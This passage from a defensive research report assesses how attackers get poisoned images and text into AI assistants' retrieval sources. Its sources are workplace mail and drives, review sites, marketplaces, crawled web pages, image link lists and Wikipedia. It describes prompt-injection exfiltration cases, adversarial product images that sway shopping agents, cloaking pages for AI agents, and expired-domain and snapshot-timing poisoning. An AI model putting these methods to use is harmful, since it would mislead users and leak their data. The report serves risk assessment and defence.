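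| GeminiJack, 2025 | Email, calendar invitation or shared document | Retrieval | Written instructions | Google patched it | SC Media; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Self-copying Word instructions, July 2026 | Outside document, such as a download | User chose it as a source | Hidden text | Two mitigations failed; still worked on 28 July 2026 | En Klype Salt |
| ChatMate, August 2026 (CVE-2026-32193) | Not established | User asked about it | Hidden text | Check Microsoft's advisory | Lahav |
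| ReLeak, December 2026 (three flaws) | Email | Retrieval | Hidden instructions in the email | Microsoft patched them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Faisal |

### What these cases prove about images

Attackers used images to extract data in several of these reports. In EchoLeak, GeminiJack and one of the ReLeak attacks, the planted instructions made the assistant write out an image address with confidential data attached. A request for that image then delivered the data to the attacker. The images weren't items in the corpus, and the assistants didn't answer from them.

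The cases show that P(enters) can be high for email. In demonstrations against the commercial product, a stranger's message got into the material that Copilot searches. They also show that an assistant can retrieve such a message during ordinary work. One planted email can be enough, as Chang and colleagues also found in the laboratory. None of this depends on what the message contains, so an attached photograph should reach the mailbox just as easily.

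Copilot may not index the pixels of an attached photograph, in which case the attack fails at P(survives | enters). Even if it does, a single photograph is harder to retrieve than EchoLeak's email. Software divides a long email into chunks, each with its own embedding, so the email can match questions on many subjects. A picture of a pump usually gets one embedding or one caption, so it matches only questions about pumps. An attacker could cover more subjects by sending a 50-page PDF to a system that indexes each page as a picture, but no published case tests this against a workplace assistant.

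Hiding an instruction in a picture requires a different method from hiding one in a Word document. Constantin reports that Word discards colour and font size before passing a document to the model, so the model can read text that a person can't see. A photograph or scanned page doesn't go through that step, so white lettering on a white page would leave nothing for the model to read. The attacker would have to make the words visible, at some risk that a person notices them, or use a subtler method such as the pixel changes of Shereen and colleagues, which processing may destroy.

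These cases provide even less support for attacks that use false visual evidence, because they all relied on instructions. Even the altered figures in Måløy's example came from a command to change them. EchoLeak and ReLeak show that an attacker could get an edited photograph into a mailbox, but no one has tested whether it would then change an answer.

*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, July 2026) describes research that comes closer, since an image did carry the instructions. According to Sood, a harmless-looking PNG file could trick AI coding assistants into exposing sensitive data. The available evidence doesn't establish that the PNG came through a shared folder or that a retriever selected it, so this can't yet be counted as a shared-folder case. The report supports the view that a model can obey instructions in an image, which bears on P(changes output), but it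 provides no evidence about how likely an image is to get into a drive index.

All six workplace cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither Microsoft nor Cato reported any victims of EchoLeak or ReLeak. The cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often attackers try them.

### Controls and their costs

The most direct control is to exclude external email from the assistant's corpus. Microsoft offers this for Copilot through its data loss prevention rules, which restrict what software may do with company data. Microsoft (2026) says that an administrator can stop Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using email from external domains. The setting is off by default and has been in public preview since June 2026. In November, Microsoft postponed general release from early 2027 to June 2027. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the setting, Copilot could no longer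 find a message from Google about payments that was still in the inbox.

If this setting had existed in 2025, it would probably have kept EchoLeak's email away from the model. It would also keep out an attached image, whatever it contained, if Copilot treats an attachment as part of its email. That makes the setting more dependable than a filter that has to recognise an attack.

The rule makes the assistant considerably less useful to anyone who works with people outside the company. The technician's assistant would lose every genuine message from the pump's supplier as well as the forged one. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule applies to old messages too, so a user may suddenly get a different answer to the same question. The rule also treats mail from a sister company as external if that company runs its own Microsoft 365 system, even when the two are formally linked. An administrator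 can limit these problems by applying the rule only to certain accounts, such as those of executives. For image attacks, it might be better to apply it to staff whose questions have physical or financial consequences, such as the technician.

The rule also leaves gaps, because Copilot continues to use SharePoint, OneDrive and internal email, which Microsoft describes as trusted internal sources. An attachment saved to SharePoint would presumably count as trusted. A forwarded attachment might too, because the rule checks the sender's domain, and a colleague who forwards it has an internal one. A company that relies on the rule should test it by sending an image from outside, having a colleague forward one copy and save another to SharePoint, and checking which copies Copilot can still find.

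For drives, the equivalent is to leave out files from other organisations until the user has accepted or opened them. A company with its own index can restrict it to drives it owns. This would block the kind of attack The Decoder describes, in which the victim never touches the document. The drawback is that the assistant can't find a contract that a client shared this morning until someone opens it. Opening a file is also a weak check, because a technician who opens a photograph from a supposed supplier will see an ordinary pump.

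Labelling outside content is less restrictive than excluding it, since the assistant can still use it. The indexing software records where each item came from, and the application shows this to the user beside the answer. The application could also give the model the label, or rank outside items lower. Bargury showed in 2024 that Copilot didn't distinguish external Teams messages from internal ones, so an impostor could pass for a colleague by using the same name. But labels are weaker than exclusion, because the model may ignore them, and users will too if half of their mail has one. EchoLeak could also stop Copilot from citing its source, so the application should attach the label rather than the model.

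A label is of little use unless it survives copying. If a supplier's photograph loses its label when someone saves it to the team folder, the protection disappears just when 40 people can open the photograph instead of one. Keeping the label means recording an item's origin in every system that handles it, which few companies will find easy. Recording origins still wouldn't catch Måløy's self-copying text, because Copilot writes it into a new document with an employee as its author.

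Tighter permissions limit the damage from all of these attackers, including insiders. The company can close folders that are open to everyone, remove guests whose projects have ended, and give suppliers an upload folder that the assistant doesn't index. An employee then checks the files before moving them to a folder that it does index. That employee should compare a new picture with the equipment or an older picture, since a forged photograph can look normal by itself. This takes staff time, and some people will lose access to files they need. Tighter permissions also don't protect the person who received the original email, because that person can always open their own mail.

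## User uploads and product catalogues

Review sites, maps and online marketplaces ask strangers for pictures, and some now run assistants that use those pictures to answer other people's questions.

### Which uploads reach other users

When a customer gives a chatbot a photograph and asks about it, the picture goes straight to the model without retrieval. If the application keeps the file inside that conversation, nobody else's answer can depend on it, so P(enters) for the shared corpus is 0. A picture supplied by an attacker may still lead to a wrong answer for that customer.

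However, companies can have good reasons to reuse uploads. For example, if a help desk's assistant searches resolved tickets for similar problems, it can use one customer's screenshot of an error message to answer the next customer. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with this kind of access, who can write to a chatbot's knowledge base through product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. They exclude attacks delivered through images, so their experiments don't show what a poisoned screenshot would do.

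The same distinction applies to insurance photographs. A claimant who edits a picture of a dented car to raise the payout is committing fraud on one claim. The picture can affect other claims only if the insurer's assistant retrieves old claims when it assesses new ones, for example to estimate a repair cost.

For any upload form, an assessor should find out where the application stores the file, which indexes read that storage and whether each index separates customers' data. The retention period matters too, because a company that keeps old tickets may decide to index them years later. Some uploads persist but affect only the uploader. Google, for instance, says that Maps can personalise a user's AI answers with photos that user has posted.

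### Two services that answer from strangers' photographs

Yelp, a review site for local businesses, has an assistant that answers questions such as whether a restaurant's patio has heating. Yelp's *Building BAA from prototype to product* (2026) describes a search index in which each photo is a separate document, and the system finds photos using both embedding similarity and caption text. New captions reach the index in under ten minutes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yelp launches new Assistant chatbot integrated into every part of the platform* (2026), by April 2026 the assistant worked across the whole site and drew on hundreds of millions of reviews, images, menus and business details.

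When a user asks about one business, the system retrieves only that business's material. If a café has 30 photos, a poisoned upload competes with those 30 rather than with every photo on Yelp. For broad questions such as "What should I know about this place?", the system uses no search terms and fetches recent reviews and photos, so a new photo could be retrieved because it is recent, whether or not it resembles the question.

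Yelp doesn't state whether the answering model receives the pictures or only their captions. It does say that the model takes its data as text, which suggests captions. If so, an edit that the caption left out would not affect the written answer. But the system also attaches relevant photos to its answers, so it could still show the user the edited photo as supporting evidence.

Google Maps is the other example. In an announcement for India, Google says its Gemini model answers questions about a place from reviews, photos, place details and the web. There is weaker evidence that photos are used by Ask Maps, a newer feature that handles broader requests such as planning a trip. Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* mentions reviews from more than 500 million contributors but not their photos.

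Google doesn't say whether Gemini examines the pixels when it answers. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Gemini had begun drafting captions for photos users contribute. If Maps searches those captions, an attacker could target the model that writes them. The effects could also spread beyond Maps, because Google says local listings draw partly on users' photos, may include AI summaries, and appear in Google Search and on other companies' websites.

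### What photo moderation looks for

Scammers have overlaid false phone numbers on photos contributed to Google Maps, hoping that people would call those numbers instead of the business (Gupta, 2023, *New ways we tackle fake contributions on Google Maps*). Google built a model to recognise such numbers, and Gupta says it blocked the vast majority of these images before publication.

Those scammers were trying to fool people who looked at the pictures. An assistant that read the same photograph could repeat the number without the odd-looking overlay that might have made a person suspicious. The case is good evidence that P(enters) is above zero for this route, because criminals did it for money on a live service. It doesn't show how often a planted photograph gets past Google's current checks.

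Google's *Tips for posting media to Maps* asks contributors to post their own photos, taken at the place itself, and to avoid screenshots, heavily manipulated pictures and added text. The 2023 version set a firmer limit on added text, allowing it to cover no more than 10% of an ordinary photo and only along one edge.

Google's *Maps user-generated content policy* describes algorithms that scan contributions for suspicious user activity, then either remove the offending content or send it to trained reviewers. Google can also restrict an account or suspend contributions for a place, an area or a category of places. A business owner who notices a false photograph can report it.

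Yelp also uses both software and people to screen uploads. Yelp (2021) reported that spammers were increasingly using photos, and that simple rules and deep learning models screened hundreds of thousands of uploads a day. Three years later, Yelp was still using its photo moderation model and had built its video screening on it (Yelp, 2024). Yelp's assistant has a separate safety classifier that looks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, but Yelp describes it as checking users' questions, not retrieved photos. Yelp also doesn't say whether photo screening finishes before a new photo becomes searchable.

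Google blocked or removed more than 200 million photos in 2022, according to Gupta, though some were merely blurry. Yelp removed more than 1 million in 2023, according to Localogy's *Yelp Demonstrates Investment in Platform Trust & Safety* (2024). Later figures mostly cover reviews and accounts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 240 Million Fake Reviews, 70 Million Edits* notes that Google gave no photo count for 2024. For 2025, Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* reports posting restrictions on more than 782,000 accounts, and Yelp reports closing more than 1.3 million accounts. Yelp attributes most of its increase in closures to scams involving fake airline phone support, so attackers evidently can open accounts in bulk. These figures don't show what share of bad photos the companies miss, because nobody has counted the ones that stayed up.

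Moderation of this kind probably works better against written instructions laid over a photograph than against realistic edits. The instructions resemble the phone-number scam, which Google has a detector for. A photograph edited to show a wheelchair ramp at a restaurant that has none isn't obscene, blurry or promotional. Google forbids such an edit, but only someone who knows the entrance would notice it.

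Faint pixel changes can also mislead the moderation software. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made 100 altered versions of ten explicit photographs so that models would take them for dolls or teddy bears. Neither of two commercial nudity detectors flagged any of the altered versions. The researchers didn't test Yelp's or Google's own filters.

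### What a marketplace seller controls

A person who uploads a photo to Yelp or Maps adds one picture to a page about someone else's business, while a marketplace seller supplies the whole listing, including its title, description and pictures, and may have many listings. Sellers also have an ordinary commercial motive, since they earn money when an assistant recommends their product.

Marketplaces can respond with identity checks, image rules, automated screening and removal, each of which would stop a different part of the problem. These controls vary between marketplaces and change over time, so an assessor should check the marketplace's current seller policy.

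**Seller verification** makes it harder to open many accounts or return under another name after a ban. It does little to stop a genuine business from altering pictures of its own real products.

Image rules can ban added text, which would remove visible instructions and "best deal" stickers. An image with faint pixel changes would still look compliant to anyone viewing it.

**Automated checks** can compare a picture with the listing's title, which should catch a photograph of the wrong product. They might also catch some pixel attacks by accident. If an attacker altered a photo of a cheap watch so that models classified it as a Rolex, a marketplace's counterfeit detector might do the same and flag the listing.

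Removing a listing takes it out of the marketplace's own search, but an outside shopping assistant that has copied the catalogue may keep the poisoned image until it next updates its index.

The six questions have these answers for the two routes:

| Question | User uploads | Product catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add items? | Usually anyone with an account | Anyone the marketplace accepts as a seller |
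| Do the pixels arrive unaltered? | Not established for Yelp or Maps | Depends on how the marketplace resizes and compresses pictures |
| Does the attacker control the accompanying text? | Partly: perhaps a caption or review, but not the rest of the page | Yes for the title and description; not for genuine customer reviews |
| How many items can one attacker add? | Many, until the service restricts the account; more with bulk accounts | Up to the marketplace's listing limit, often with several pictures each |
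| How long do they stay? | Until the uploader or the service removes them | Until the seller or marketplace removes them; outside copies may last longer |
| Whose questions can they reach? | Those of anyone who asks about that place, if the upload joins a shared corpus | Those of any shopper whose request fits the listing |

### Experiments on altered product images

Many AI shopping systems first retrieve a handful of candidate products and then ask a language model to compare them (*SCI-Defense*, 2026). Nearly all the recent experiments on altered product pictures start at the second stage, with the attacker's product already among the candidates. They therefore measure something close to P(changes output) and do not test P(retrieved).

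Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, collected Amazon listings in ten categories and had a model rank them ten at a time. They treated each product in turn as the attacker's and altered its picture, its text or both. On average, changing the picture alone moved the product up 1.30 places, changing the text alone moved it up 0.73, and changing both moved it up 2.25.

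The combined attack achieved half of the greatest possible gain, since a product that starts at a random position among ten can climb at most 4.5 places on average. However, Du and colleagues ran every experiment in the white-box setting, on one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A real seller would have to prepare the image on a public model and hope that it worked on the marketplace's private one. When Du and colleagues imitated an ordinary seller by asking commercial AI tools to improve the listing, the gain was only 0.30 places.

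Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested agents that shop from screenshots. In each of 200 scenarios, the user wanted the cheapest product, and the agent saw an expensive one and a cheap one in the style of Amazon, eBay or Taobao. Faint changes to the expensive product's picture made two open agents choose it in 82% and 79% of scenarios, up from 4% without the attack. The rate was 35% to 41% in black-box tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are closed models that are now old.

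Their attacker also needed to know the screenshot's layout in advance, which a seller usually wouldn't, and Qian and Kang say the results don't describe live shopping. The changes survived heavy JPEG compression, so an assessor shouldn't rely on recompression to remove them. Combining more robust image encoders with a step that verified the choice before acting cut the success rate below 10%, but also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

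Zhang and colleagues tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, with attacks they prepared using public image encoders. When shown a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio, every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch to make models mistake it for a Rolex, every model recommended the cheaper watch instead. Most models also stopped recommending a $400 Apple Watch after the researchers made its picture resemble a toy to the models, changing each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255.

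In another test, they gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's shopping-capable browser, a screenshot of Amazon search results in which they had replaced one product picture with an altered image of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch. The test used a commercial agent and a realistic page, but the altered image never passed through Amazon's upload checks or search ranking. The product tests were single demonstrations, so they provide no success rate.

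Zhang and colleagues also report that their attacks work less well on pictures with prominent text, because models read the words, and that the noise can be visible in large images. A verbose answer may also reveal the attack, as when Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, brandless shoes and called them Air Jordans. A shopper who saw the shoes would notice the mismatch, but an agent with permission to buy might complete the order first.

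A seller can influence these models with visible changes alone. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to change features such as lighting and background while keeping the product recognisable. Their tests covered nine models and 100 product photographs from 20 categories, as well as pictures of houses, hotels and job candidates. The models chose the edited versions significantly more often in head-to-head comparisons, and in a separate experiment people were swayed too. Making the backgrounds and lighting of competing pictures more alike reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A marketplace would find it hard to ban such edits, because much of this is ordinary advertising.

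A product's position in an image also affects whether a model chooses it. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) found that commercial models choosing from photographs of shop shelves favoured products near the top of the image. Being on the top shelf rather than the bottom one multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by roughly 1.9 to 3.3 for the models, compared with 1.1 for people. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, two of the models favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top. A listing near the top of a screenshot therefore has an advantage even before anyone alters its picture.

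Text may be an easier target than pixels. One text-only attack in *SCI-Defense* moved a valve hose from tenth place to first by adding text to its listing that read like a satisfied customer's reasoning. *E-GEO* (2025) studied rewritten text in lists of ten products, using a language model as a stand-in for commercial shopping engines, whose workings sellers can't see. Pictures had more effect than text in Du and colleagues' experiments, but the valve hose result shows that this isn't a general rule. Sellers control both pictures and text, so a defence that inspects only pictures would miss much of the risk.

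Visual search is different because the shopper searches with an image. Zhang and colleagues found that searching with an altered photograph of Donald Trump made Google's reverse image search return results about Elon Musk. They planted nothing in Google's index. The result suggests that image matching in a live search engine is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that a seller could get a planted picture to the top of the results.

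Research on product recommenders goes back further. *Band Together* (2026) describes TAaMR, a 2020 attack that altered a product's picture so that the recommender's image model would place the product in a popular category. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combined altered pictures with manipulated records of user behaviour. Such recommenders typically use past behaviour to predict what a shopper will like, so these attacks are a poor guide to what would work against an assistant that retrieves products to answer a question.

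### The malicious seller in poisoning research

To explain why poisoning a RAG system matters, Ha and colleagues describe a dishonest seller who subtly changes product images so that a shopping assistant gives low-quality goods false recommendations or inflated ratings.

Their experiments tested only part of that scenario. As in the scenario, the attacker supplied both an image and its text, could add only a few items and had no access to the other stored items. With one planted image-text pair per question, the system gave the attacker's answer up to 56% of the time on one set of questions. This suggests that someone with a seller's control over a listing could plant a false answer.

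However, the questions came from two general question sets unrelated to shopping, with stores of 229 and 2,115 items. In the basic attack, one AI model wrote a false caption for each question and another generated a matching picture, so nobody modified an existing product photograph. The attacker also knew every question in advance, which a seller would not. Each question had only one or two genuine items to support the right answer, while a request for running shoes might fit hundreds of listings.

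Ha and colleagues measured wrong answers to factual questions. They didn't ask the system to recommend anything or report a rating, and their experiments didn't include seller checks or image rules. If a marketplace keeps ratings as separate data, a picture would have to make the assistant ignore or misreport a rating it already had.

### Twenty listings in a category of 2,000

Suppose a marketplace has 10 million listings, including 2,000 for bicycle lamps, and one dishonest seller owns 20 of those. A shopper asks the marketplace's assistant for a bright rear lamp for commuting. The seller's poisoning rate across the whole catalogue is only 20 in 10 million, or 0.0002%.

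But any reasonable retriever scores saucepans and novels far below lamps for this question, so the 9,998,000 listings that aren't lamps make almost no difference to which lamps it returns. The seller has 20 of the 2,000 lamp listings, or 1%.

The importance of that share is easiest to see if the retriever picks its top 10 at random from the *N* listings that compete. The chance that it picks at least one of the seller's 20 is

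P = 1 − C(*N* − 20, 10) / C(*N*, 10)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Listings that compete | Seller's share | Chance of at least one in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (whole catalogue) | 0.0002% | 0.002% |
| 4,000 (if the category doubled) | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 2,000 (all bicycle lamps) | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 (lamps that meet a narrow request) | 20% | 90% |

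An assessor who used the catalogue total would underestimate the chance almost 5,000-fold. If the marketplace added 90 million products but no bicycle lamps, the seller's share of the catalogue would fall tenfold, but the chance would stay at 9.6%. The last row assumes all 20 of the seller's lamps meet the narrow request, which a seller could try to arrange by writing the descriptions to fit.

Real retrievers rank items rather than choosing at random. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a part of Taobao's image search that orders candidate products by the predicted chance that the shopper will click. A seller's lamp would first have to become a candidate and then get a higher predicted chance of a click than the others. A new listing might be kept out because it lacks sales history or good reviews, though a carefully altered picture might help it in.

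How far the lamp has to climb still depends on the size of its category. If the seller's best lamp ranks 40th and the assistant considers ten, it has to overtake 30 others. If the category doubled in size with similar products, the lamp would rank about 80th and have to overtake 70. An attack like that of Du and colleagues, which reorders ten candidates, wouldn't help in either case, because the lamp wouldn't be among the ten given to the model.

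If the marketplace's display rules limit the assistant to one listing per seller, the 20 lamps still give the seller 20 chances of a place on the list, but they can't push every honest competitor off it.

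## Crawled web pages, encyclopedias and image link lists

Anyone can put a picture on the public web without opening a seller account or knowing an employee's email address. Whether that picture reaches an assistant depends on how the assistant's operator collects web images.

The operator may run a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads what it finds. The system stores a copy of each picture and retrieves from the stored copies until the crawler visits again. Some crawlers follow links across the whole web, while others visit only sites that a company has chosen, such as its suppliers' sites.

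Operators can also start from someone else's list of image addresses. The best-known lists come from LAION, a non-profit group whose largest list, LAION-5B, pairs five billion addresses with captions taken from web pages. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Users have to download each picture from its address, perhaps years after the maintainers did.

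When a user asks a question, an assistant with live search sends a query to a search engine and passes some of the results to the model. The operator doesn't need to store web images, because the search engine's index serves as the corpus and its ranking replaces the retriever.

### Publishing on one's own site

An attacker who owns a website controls the pixels of every picture on it, along with the file names, captions and surrounding text. No moderator checks the pictures before they go online. The harder step is getting a system to collect the pictures and then retrieve them.

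Google says it doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page, even one that follows its guidelines. It also says it doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. Its crawlers download images as well as text, but Google has separate crawlers for products such as Google Images and Google Shopping. Finding a page in ordinary search results therefore doesn't prove that its pictures are in the image index.

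An indexed picture still has to outrank the others that match the question, and unoptimised text rarely ranks that high in a large collection. An edited photograph of the Eiffel Tower would compete with a huge number of genuine ones, while one of a discontinued feed pump might compete with only three. An attacker with a new website therefore has the best chance with questions that few other pages answer, which often include technical questions at work.

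If a company's crawler visits only chosen sites, an attacker can't plant an image by setting up a new website. The attacker has to get it onto one of the chosen sites, for example through a comment section, a public gallery or a marketplace listing that passes moderation. The managed version of Bedrock keeps images embedded in crawled pages, so its customers should check which of their chosen sites let strangers post.

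A site owner can also send different content to different visitors. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, warn that a malicious site could show instructions only to particular AI agents and harmless pages to everyone else. The same should be possible with pictures. The site would send the search engine's crawler a genuine photograph, which the search engine would rank well, and send the edited version to an assistant that fetched the picture when a user asked a question. This would fail if the assistant used the search engine's stored copy, so an assessor should find out which copy the model receives.

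### Buying lapsed domains from a published list

Hundreds of papers on poisoning training data assume that the attacker can change the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could do so and found two ways, one of which exploits lists of image addresses.

If the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone can register it. Published lists still contain the old image addresses, so the new owner can return any picture to a program that requests one of them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers saw one picture when they compiled the list and later users download another.

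To estimate the cost, they looked for expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale and ranked them by the number of listed images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public lists. That is about 40,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 75,000 of those in COYO-700M. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images.

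Older lists generally contain more expired domains. In LAION-400M, released in 2021, 0.71% of the images were linked from expired domains, compared with 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. A new list isn't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

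The attack matters only if people still download from these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived. They answered every request with an error message, so they didn't poison anything. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, using strict criteria to exclude ordinary web crawlers.

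The attacker can't change a caption or add an address to the list. But the list is public, so they can read it first and buy the domains listed with the most useful captions.

### What a swapped picture does in a retrieval corpus

Carlini and colleagues studied training sets, but the swap works the same way whatever the downloader plans to do with the images. A company building a searchable image library from LAION-400M would receive the same replacement images as a laboratory training a model on it.

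Whether the retriever returns a replacement image depends on what it searches. If it searches the list's captions, the replacement keeps the original caption. An attacker who took over the address of a picture captioned "giraffe" could put any image there, and it would still match questions about giraffes. If the system computes embeddings from the pictures it downloads, the replacement has to look enough like a giraffe to rank well.

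The most exposed design would use embeddings computed when the list was new but fetch each image only at query time. The retriever would then rank the original image, but the model would receive the replacement.

Carlini and colleagues measured the damage from training a model on altered images, so their results don't carry over to retrieval. For each picture they wanted a CLIP model to misjudge, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. After training, the model assigned the attacker's label to 60% of the pictures in one test, and in another a safety filter wrongly flagged about 90% as explicit. Poisoned training data could still affect retrieval indirectly, because many shared-embedding retrievers use CLIP-like encoders. An encoder trained on poisoned data could misrank images in a corpus that contained no poisoned images.

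The 0.01% figure also has a different meaning for retrieval. Suppose a company takes *n* pictures at random from a list in which an attacker controls 0.01%. The chance that it takes at least one of the attacker's is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

A library of 10,000 pictures has a 63% chance of including at least one that the attacker controls, and a library of 100,000 is almost certain to include one. But if only 50 pictures in the library match a particular question, the chance that the attacker controls any of them is 0.5%. An attacker who bought domains without looking at the captions would probably get pictures into the library but affect very few answers.

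A careful attacker could do much better for common subjects. Carlini and colleagues chose ten everyday categories, such as apples, and found at least 1,000 captions mentioning each one on lapsed domains that cost no more than $1,000 for all ten categories together. A particular model of feed pump probably appears in few of these captions, if any, so lists are a better route for general questions than for specialised ones.

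A company's own crawl can have the same weakness. If a supplier goes out of business and its domain lapses, the crawler may keep visiting the address after a stranger has bought it. The stranger would then control the text as well as the pictures, whereas someone who buys a domain from an image link list controls only the pictures. A page on a reliable site may also load a picture from another domain that has lapsed. Attackers already buy expired domains to distribute malware and take over email addresses, among other purposes, so a company should regularly check who owns the domains it crawls.

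### What list maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that no longer match if anyone changes it. The maintainers of six lists now publish hashes of their images: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B, and Google's CC3M and Conceptual 12M. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

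Users don't have to run the check, and many have reason not to, since it can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, often because a site had resized or re-encoded them. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional for this reason.

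Unlike cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes allow small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design a picture to match one, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without cryptographic hashes.

An operator building a retrieval corpus may accept strict checking more readily than a laboratory that wants as much training data as possible would, because a library of 1.1 million verified pictures is still useful. If the operator then keeps its own copies instead of fetching the pictures again, a domain that lapses later can't affect them.

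### Editing a site that people already trust

An attacker who edits Wikipedia doesn't have to get a site noticed, because search engines and assistants already use Wikipedia. But other editors can undo the change, often within minutes.

In November 2018 a vandal inserted a picture of a penis into Donald Trump's Wikipedia article, and Apple's assistant, Siri, displayed it when users asked about the president, according to The Independent's *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image*. The questions that produced it included "Who is Donald Trump?" and "How old is Donald Trump?" The television station KHOU reported that USA Today reporters reproduced the result on an iPhone that evening.

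iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* describes editors removing the picture while vandals kept putting it back. 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple, thought Siri had probably copied the article while it was vandalised and had not yet refreshed its copy. If so, quick reversal on Wikipedia didn't protect Siri's users, because Siri had already stored the bad version. Apple stopped showing images for those questions later the same day. USA Today's *Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today* (2018) reports that Google's Assistant showed correct pictures for the same questions.

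Siri displayed the picture without having a language model interpret it, so the case provides no evidence about P(changes output). It does show that an outsider could get a picture into a live assistant's source material and have it shown in answer to ordinary questions. The prank was also much easier to notice than a slight edit to a photograph would be.

### Editing just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they call frontrunning, involves timing a malicious Wikipedia edit so that it is live when the article is copied for a snapshot. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to build datasets. At the time of the study, it produced English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit copied into a snapshot stays there even if an editor reverts it on the live site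 a minute later.

An attacker has to edit the article before the process copies it, but not so early that someone reverts the edit first. The process worked through articles in a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. For each article, they estimated

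P(edit enters snapshot) = P(edit precedes copying) × P(no reversion before copying)

with the second probability calculated for edits that were early enough. Averaged over the encyclopedia, this gave 6.5%. They made no edits themselves, and the figure uses conservative assumptions about timing. It also leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast an account can edit and its power to block vandals, so nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of all articles at once. An attacker interested in a single article wouldn't need to, and could try again before the next snapshot.

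Smaller editions were often easier targets. Twenty-two of the other languages analysed had a higher estimated rate than English. The median across languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

This applies directly to any retrieval corpus built from Wikipedia snapshots, where a bad edit remains until the operator rebuilds the corpus from a newer snapshot, which could take weeks or years. It applies less directly to pictures, because Carlini and colleagues analysed edits to articles, not to image files. An article refers to its pictures by file name, so an attacker could change that name in the article without altering the original picture. An operator who later downloaded the pictures named in the snapshot would then get the picture the attacker chose, if its file still existed.

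Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a whole day, which they estimated would protect about 90% of articles from a malicious edit at a random time. It could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either proposal. An operator could get similar protection by using only article versions that had survived for several days before the snapshot.

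### How Wikimedia Commons reviews pictures

Many of Wikipedia's pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, a shared library of free media that other websites also use. Changing a file there can change it on every page that displays it. Wikimedia Commons' *Don't be bold* urges caution because altering an existing image may affect many people. An old request on Wikimedia's bug tracker, filed under the name wiki.bugzilla, proposed barring new users from replacing files until they had at least ten accepted uploads, because vandalised images were spreading to other projects.

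According to Wikimedia Commons' *Overwriting existing files*, the community decided in September 2023 that the software should stop most users from replacing other people's files. Only users with autopatrol status can now do so, though others can request an exception for a particular file. A footnote in the guideline still says that any account more than four days old can replace a file, but this appears to predate the change.

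The restriction covers other people's files, so an attacker might get around it by uploading a good photograph, waiting until several articles used it, and then replacing it with an edited version. The guideline forbids substantial changes, and another editor could restore the original, but someone would have to notice the change first, and a small one, such as an extra toe on a bird, might not stand out in a list of recent changes.

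New uploads go online before anyone reviews them. Wikimedia Commons' *Patrol* says that volunteers check new files afterwards and either mark them as acceptable or propose them for deletion. It describes "a big backlog", and files leave the queue of unchecked uploads after 30 days even if nobody has checked them. The software automatically marks uploads by autopatrol users as checked.

Patrollers look for vandalism and for files outside the project's scope, so a realistic edited photograph could get past them, as it could on Yelp or Google Maps.

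A new file has little influence until an article uses it, and adding it to an article exposes it to a second check by that article's editors. An operator who indexes Commons directly loses this check, because the corpus then includes files that no article has used.

### The six questions for web images

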